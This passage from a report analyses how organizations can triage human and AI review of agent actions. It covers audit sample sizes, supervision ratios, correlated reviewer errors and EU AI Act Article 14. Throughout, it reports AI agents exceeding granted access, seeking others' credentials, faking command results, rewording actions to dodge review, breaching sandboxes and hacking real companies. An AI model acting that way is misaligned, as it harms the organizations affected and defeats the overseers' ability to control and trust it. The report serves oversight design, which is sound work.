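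| Ranking | Swedish mammograms | Confirmed outcomes exist and stay valid | Not good enough to decide what goes unread (inference) |
| Self-declaration | Meta's product teams | The producer describes the work honestly and completely | Fails as a reason to skip review |
| Safe defaults | Google's compiler rules | A tool can rule out a whole class of harm | Carries over best, but needs regular testing |
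| Dropping the tail | NIST's vulnerability database | Somebody notices harm in time to repair it | Works only for actions the organization can undo (inference) |
| Random audit | Anthropic's transcript samples | Harm is common enough for a sample to contain some | Measures risk but prevents little |
| Default-allow | The Shanghai eye hospital | Waiting does more harm than an unreviewed error | Fails; refusing by default is safer (inference) |

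Universal review fails most clearly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. More reviewers would help, and in Turan's simulation, adding review capacity helped more than adjusting the filter. When the reviewer's capacity rose from 10 reviews to 50, the best share of actions to escalate rose only from 64% to 72%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best setting fell from 56% to 22%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so these figures show at most the direction of the effect.

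*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This approach requires a way to identify those actions.

### Exempting actions by type

A hospital that lets a laxative order skip pharmacist review assumes that the type of order predicts how much harm an error can do. Sorting an AI agent's commands this way, so that deleting a file needs review and reading one doesn't, is less reliable because a command's type can be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic points out that a "push", which uploads code to a shared repository, can be routine or a leak depending on whether the repository is private. In another case at the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude requested a role with full administrative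 control. A filter that looked only at the type of action would treat that request the same as one for a read-only role, since both are requests for a cloud role.

Agents can also move their work into a category that is exempt from review. In Ji and colleagues' tests, they replaced deletion commands with unreviewed file edits. Hospitals rarely have this problem, because a doctor usually can't substitute an exempt drug, such as a laxative, for a reviewed one, such as morphine.

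Categories based on effects should work better. A program can often check whether an action sends data outside the organization, gives the agent more access or destroys something that has no backup. These actions could be few enough for people to review, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. It is unclear how much of the total harm they would account for, because nobody seems to have published a study that compares harm rates for exempt and reviewed actions.

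People would also have to agree on which actions count as safe. Turan had a language model label 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but two security engineers with different tolerances for risk could easily disagree as much.

### Hard stops and dismissible warnings

A hard stop doesn't depend on anyone's attention, which is a large advantage when agents act quickly, but it needs a rule that recognizes the dangerous action. Rules that look for particular words are easy to get past, and Turan's test set includes a deletion command written in an encoded form and a branch name spelled with look-alike letters. Putting the stop on the resource is safer. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete a database, it can't do so however it words the command, although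 it may still look for someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

Warnings that a person can dismiss carry over badly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. These developers dismissed correct warnings, whereas doctors who override drug warnings can often defend the decision because many of those warnings are irrelevant.

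The middle tier therefore needs someone other than the agent or a hurried user to judge the case, as pharmacists do at the children's hospital in Shanghai. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes another possibility. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or return control to a person, who changes the details or adds information before the action runs. Having to edit an action may keep people more alert than having to confirm it with a click, though the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code doesn't establish this.

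### Ranking without confirmed outcomes

The developers of the Swedish screening software had thousands of confirmed cancers to work with, but there is much less data on agents. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach, all of which somebody had noticed. Like the model trained on withdrawn drug orders, a model trained on such cases would mostly find mistakes that people already catch.

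Labels may also go out of date. Tumors look much the same from one year to the next, but a company can replace the model behind its agents several times a year, and the new model may fail in new ways. The closest evidence comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The paper describes a detector that takes statements two language models both accepted and ranks them by how likely it is that both models were wrong. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets not used in training.

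The drop matters a great deal when experts can read only the top of the list. Suppose a ranking of agent actions had the same AUROCs, and the scores of harmful and harmless actions followed overlapping bell curves of equal width. Experts who read the top 1% would find about 15% of the harmful actions at an AUROC of 0.82, but less than 4% at 0.65. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, experts would read 1,000 actions and find about 15 harmful ones at the higher AUROC and about 4 at the lower.

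Reading 1,000 actions at random would find only one, so even the weaker ranking is a sensible way to use spare hours. But that ranking doesn't justify leaving the rest unreviewed. In Sweden one radiologist still read every low-scoring mammogram, and an agent's low-scoring actions would need a similar check, such as a classifier that can block them.

### Relying on the agent's own description

An agent's description of its own work can be as unreliable as a product team's answers at Meta, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation misled a monitor, and some of OpenAI's agents faked the results of commands.

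Users depend on such descriptions more than they may realize. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build each agent to present its processing in its own way, so users see what the developers chose to display instead of what an overseer would need.

An agent's admission is still useful, because a monitor that stops an agent for calling its own conduct unauthorized will rarely stop it wrongly. An organization can therefore let an agent's statements increase review but never reduce it.

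A declaration from the person who assigns the task works much better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating the agent's limits in the request cut the miss rate of Claude Code's checker from 67% to 8%. Self-declaration carries over in this form, as long as someone remembers to state the limits.

### Safe defaults against persistent agents

Google's compiler rules made most expert reviews unnecessary because the compiler could check the property that mattered. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a sandbox with no access to the internet or live data. The agent can then run thousands of commands without anyone reading them, and none of them can leak data or delete a customer's records.

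This works only if the barrier holds, and in 2026 barriers repeatedly failed in tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer who meets a barrier usually asks for an exemption, but a large group of agents may keep trying until one gets through. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap during a task, and 20,000 agents work independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds it. If the agents can exchange messages, that agent can then tell the others how to get through.

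Anthropic notes that sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. And a sandbox can't prevent harm from capabilities that the task requires. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send email, so it could still send the wrong one. An organization could limit the recipients or the number of messages per hour, then have a person or a classifier check the messages that those limits allow.

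Safe defaults are still the best of the nine designs for agents because they are the only design in which the expert's workload doesn't grow with the number of actions. Experts would need to spend some of the time they save on attacking the sandbox themselves and confirming before each run that internet access is blocked.

### Dropping the tail and default-allow

NIST's analysts can set aside most software flaws because somebody usually notices an attack, and most users can still install a fix afterwards. Both conditions are doubtful for agents. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Some harmful actions also can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

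Even an action that looks reversible can be undone only for a limited time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted table only if someone notices the loss within that time. Anthropic found its earliest break-in after about seven months. A reasonable rule would be to leave an action unreviewed only if the organization can undo it, has a record of it, and would probably discover the damage before the backup expires. Edits to code under version control often qualify. This rule is an inference from the incidents, and nobody has published a comparison of companies that do and don't follow such a rule.

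Default-allow made some sense at the Shanghai eye hospital because a patient was waiting at the counter, but an agent can usually wait. If its actions proceeded whenever no reviewer answered, an attacker could also get one through by flooding the queue. Anthropic says that in unattended runs with no permission mode set, Claude Code denies actions that need approval unless a rule or another program approves them.

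Refusing by default also has drawbacks. People whose agents stall tend to disable whatever is blocking them, and Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Stopping can also be dangerous when an agent is halfway through moving a database. Before a task like that begins, someone has to design a safe point for the agent to return to.

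### What 30,000 clean checks can show

Exemption, ranking and dropping the tail all leave actions unread, so an organization that uses them needs to audit a random sample of those actions. Suppose a share r of the unread actions is harmful. The chance that n random checks find no harm is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so if n checks find no harm, the organization can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence level takes about 30,000 checks that find no harm.

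This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action. A reviewer who recognizes only a share d of them needs 3/(rd) checks instead.

| Share of harmful actions the reviewer recognizes | Clean checks needed | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 37,500 | 1,250 |
| 60% | 50,000 | 1,667 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | about 221,000 | about 7,400 |

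An organization can learn d only by measuring it, for example by planting harmful actions in the sample. Without that test, a clean audit could mean either that the agents are safe or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

Even after a clean result, the true rate could be just under one in 10,000, which at 100,000 actions a day would mean almost ten harmful actions daily. A fairly safe system can also easily fail the audit. If the true rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 perfect checks would find no harmful actions only 22% of the time. A single harmful action in the sample raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the organization would need about 47,000 checks in total, with no further finding, to bring it back to one in 10,000.

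The checks also have to be independent. A reviewer who reads all 100 actions in each of 300 sessions has read 30,000 actions. But if a problem affects whole sessions, as a mistaken belief about a simulation would, the audit amounts to only 300 checks and rules out only a rate above one session in a hundred. If the model is replaced or its instructions change, the audit has to start again, because the old sample describes the old agent.

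An audit takes far less expert time if it concentrates on the most dangerous actions. Suppose 800 of the 100,000 daily actions are irreversible. Reading 3,000 of those, collected over several days, takes 100 hours. If none is harmful, the audit rules out a harm rate above one in 1,000, which is less than one harmful irreversible action a day. With the same 3,000 checks spread over all actions, the organization could not rule out as many as 100 harmful actions a day. Concentrating the audit would tell the organization almost nothing about the other 99,200 daily actions, so the plan is good only if the organization can undo them.

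### How many agents one person can supervise

An audit measures what happened after the agents have acted. Supervising them as they work raises a different capacity problem, which robotics researchers studied long before language models. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced measures of how much attention a robot demands, including "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can handle. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define two quantities behind it. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

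fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and each check takes five, one person can check six other agents in that time, and so oversee seven in total.

Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical machines that work independently. The bound also assumes a perfect schedule, in which each agent needs attention just as the person finishes with the previous one. With seven agents the schedule has no slack, because seven checks take 35 minutes, the length of the whole cycle. If all seven raise an alarm at once, the last one waits 30 minutes, either standing idle or continuing past the point where somebody should have checked it.

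Less extreme bunching also causes delays. The next table is based on a standard queueing model in which an agent stops until its check is finished. The averages are still 30 minutes unattended and five minutes per check, but both times now vary at random.

| Agents | Alarms that arrive while the person is busy | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 | 53% | 4.1 minutes |
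| 7 | 74% | 7.9 minutes |

With seven agents, the person would be idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet the agents would still wait nearly eight minutes on average, because alarms bunch up and the person can't use quiet periods to handle alarms that haven't arrived yet. Alarms from real agents probably bunch more than this, because the agents may share a model, a server and a set of instructions, so one outage or misleading instruction can stop them all at once.

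Practice is closer to the lower rows. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, and eight said they usually ran three. One who ran five or six described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The researchers then gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which agent needed attention. With it, participants completed 63% more tasks per hour and supervised one more agent at their peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard seems to have saved more time in finding the right agent than in checking its work.

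The formula's deeper limitation for safety is that neglect time measures how long a machine keeps performing well, and an agent can perform well while doing harm. Claude made steady progress on its hacking exercises while breaking into real companies. An agent that could be productive for eight hours may need a safety check after eight minutes, so a manager who bases the ratio on productivity would assign far too many agents to each person.

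### Whether AI reviewers end the scarcity

All of these verdicts depend on the assumption that reviewers are scarce, and organizations might not need triage at all if AI can review everything. An AI reviewer can read every action and doesn't get tired. Auto mode's classifier far outperformed people in Anthropic's experiment, and Claude helped the company search 481 million transcripts. Automated review also helps against attackers who hide instructions in web pages. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, such attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's Codex with full access, but 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

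The main difficulty is that AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the panel is worth about

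k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would never be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, although independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others.

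Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Today's models are much stronger than those studied, so the trend may have changed.

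Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a reviewer model from another developer helps less than expected. They tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

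Their formula explains why. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The next table applies this to 100 harmful actions. It assumes the first checker misses 17 of them, because auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions. The correlations come from judgments about statements, so the results only illustrate what might happen with agents.

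| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Actions both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17 |
| Fully independent | 17% | 0 | 2.9 |
| Different family | 17% | 0.26 | 6.6 |
| Same family | 17% | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 5.8 |

A second checker is worth having in every row, since even one from the same family halves the misses. But that still leaves more than twice as many misses as there would be if the two checkers' errors were independent. A same-family checker that is more accurate than the first does slightly better than a different-family checker that is only as accurate as the first.

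Other results are more favorable to using several models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

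This is a substantial gain, though the mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors. Song could not tell how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a stronger one. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model did no better than the original. The study is also small, and some of its records are incomplete.

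Human reviewers don't necessarily catch what a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar overlap in medicine, where tumors that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes a "paired-error audit", in which a hospital gives clinicians and the AI the same cases and counts how often both are wrong. A company could run the same audit on its security engineers and its classifier, using planted actions.

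The checker also has to be checked, and part of this can be automatic. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answers. A company could ask its classifier whether an action is authorized and, separately, whether it is unauthorized. But a model that consistently holds a false belief will pass the test, and such a belief led Claude to attack real systems.

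A third model added to supervise the second would also need checking, and participants in the Duke Clinical Research Institute's think tank warned that supervisory agents can make a system more complex and fragile. Eventually a person has to read a sample, test the classifier with planted actions and decide the ambiguous cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that overseers may lose these skills if they rarely practice them.

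AI reviewers can therefore handle the volume of reading, but expert judgment remains scarce. For routine actions, the evidence already favors a classifier over a tired user. An organization that adopts a classifier would still need experts to measure its errors and review irreversible actions. This takes far fewer people than reviewing every action, and the number needed depends mainly on how often the agents and the classifier change.

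### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. Most coding agents would fall outside these categories, but an agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

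- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It doesn't require a person to approve every action, which leaves room for triage. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration or border uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

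The article sets no minimum for coverage, detection rate or number of overseers. A company could give one person a stop button for 500 agents and argue that the person can intervene, even though OpenAI's staff needed more than five hours to begin stopping their tests after an alert. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, said in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that a company can give an overseer two pages of instructions and mark the requirement as met, but it won't know whether the instructions work until it tests how the person behaves. He acknowledged that such tests are slow and expensive.

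Technical standards could make the requirement more precise, but most are still in development. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, Article 14 applies from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives a date of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It adds that companies can keep selling a system lawfully on the market before its deadline, without new obligations,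 as long as they don't significantly change its design.
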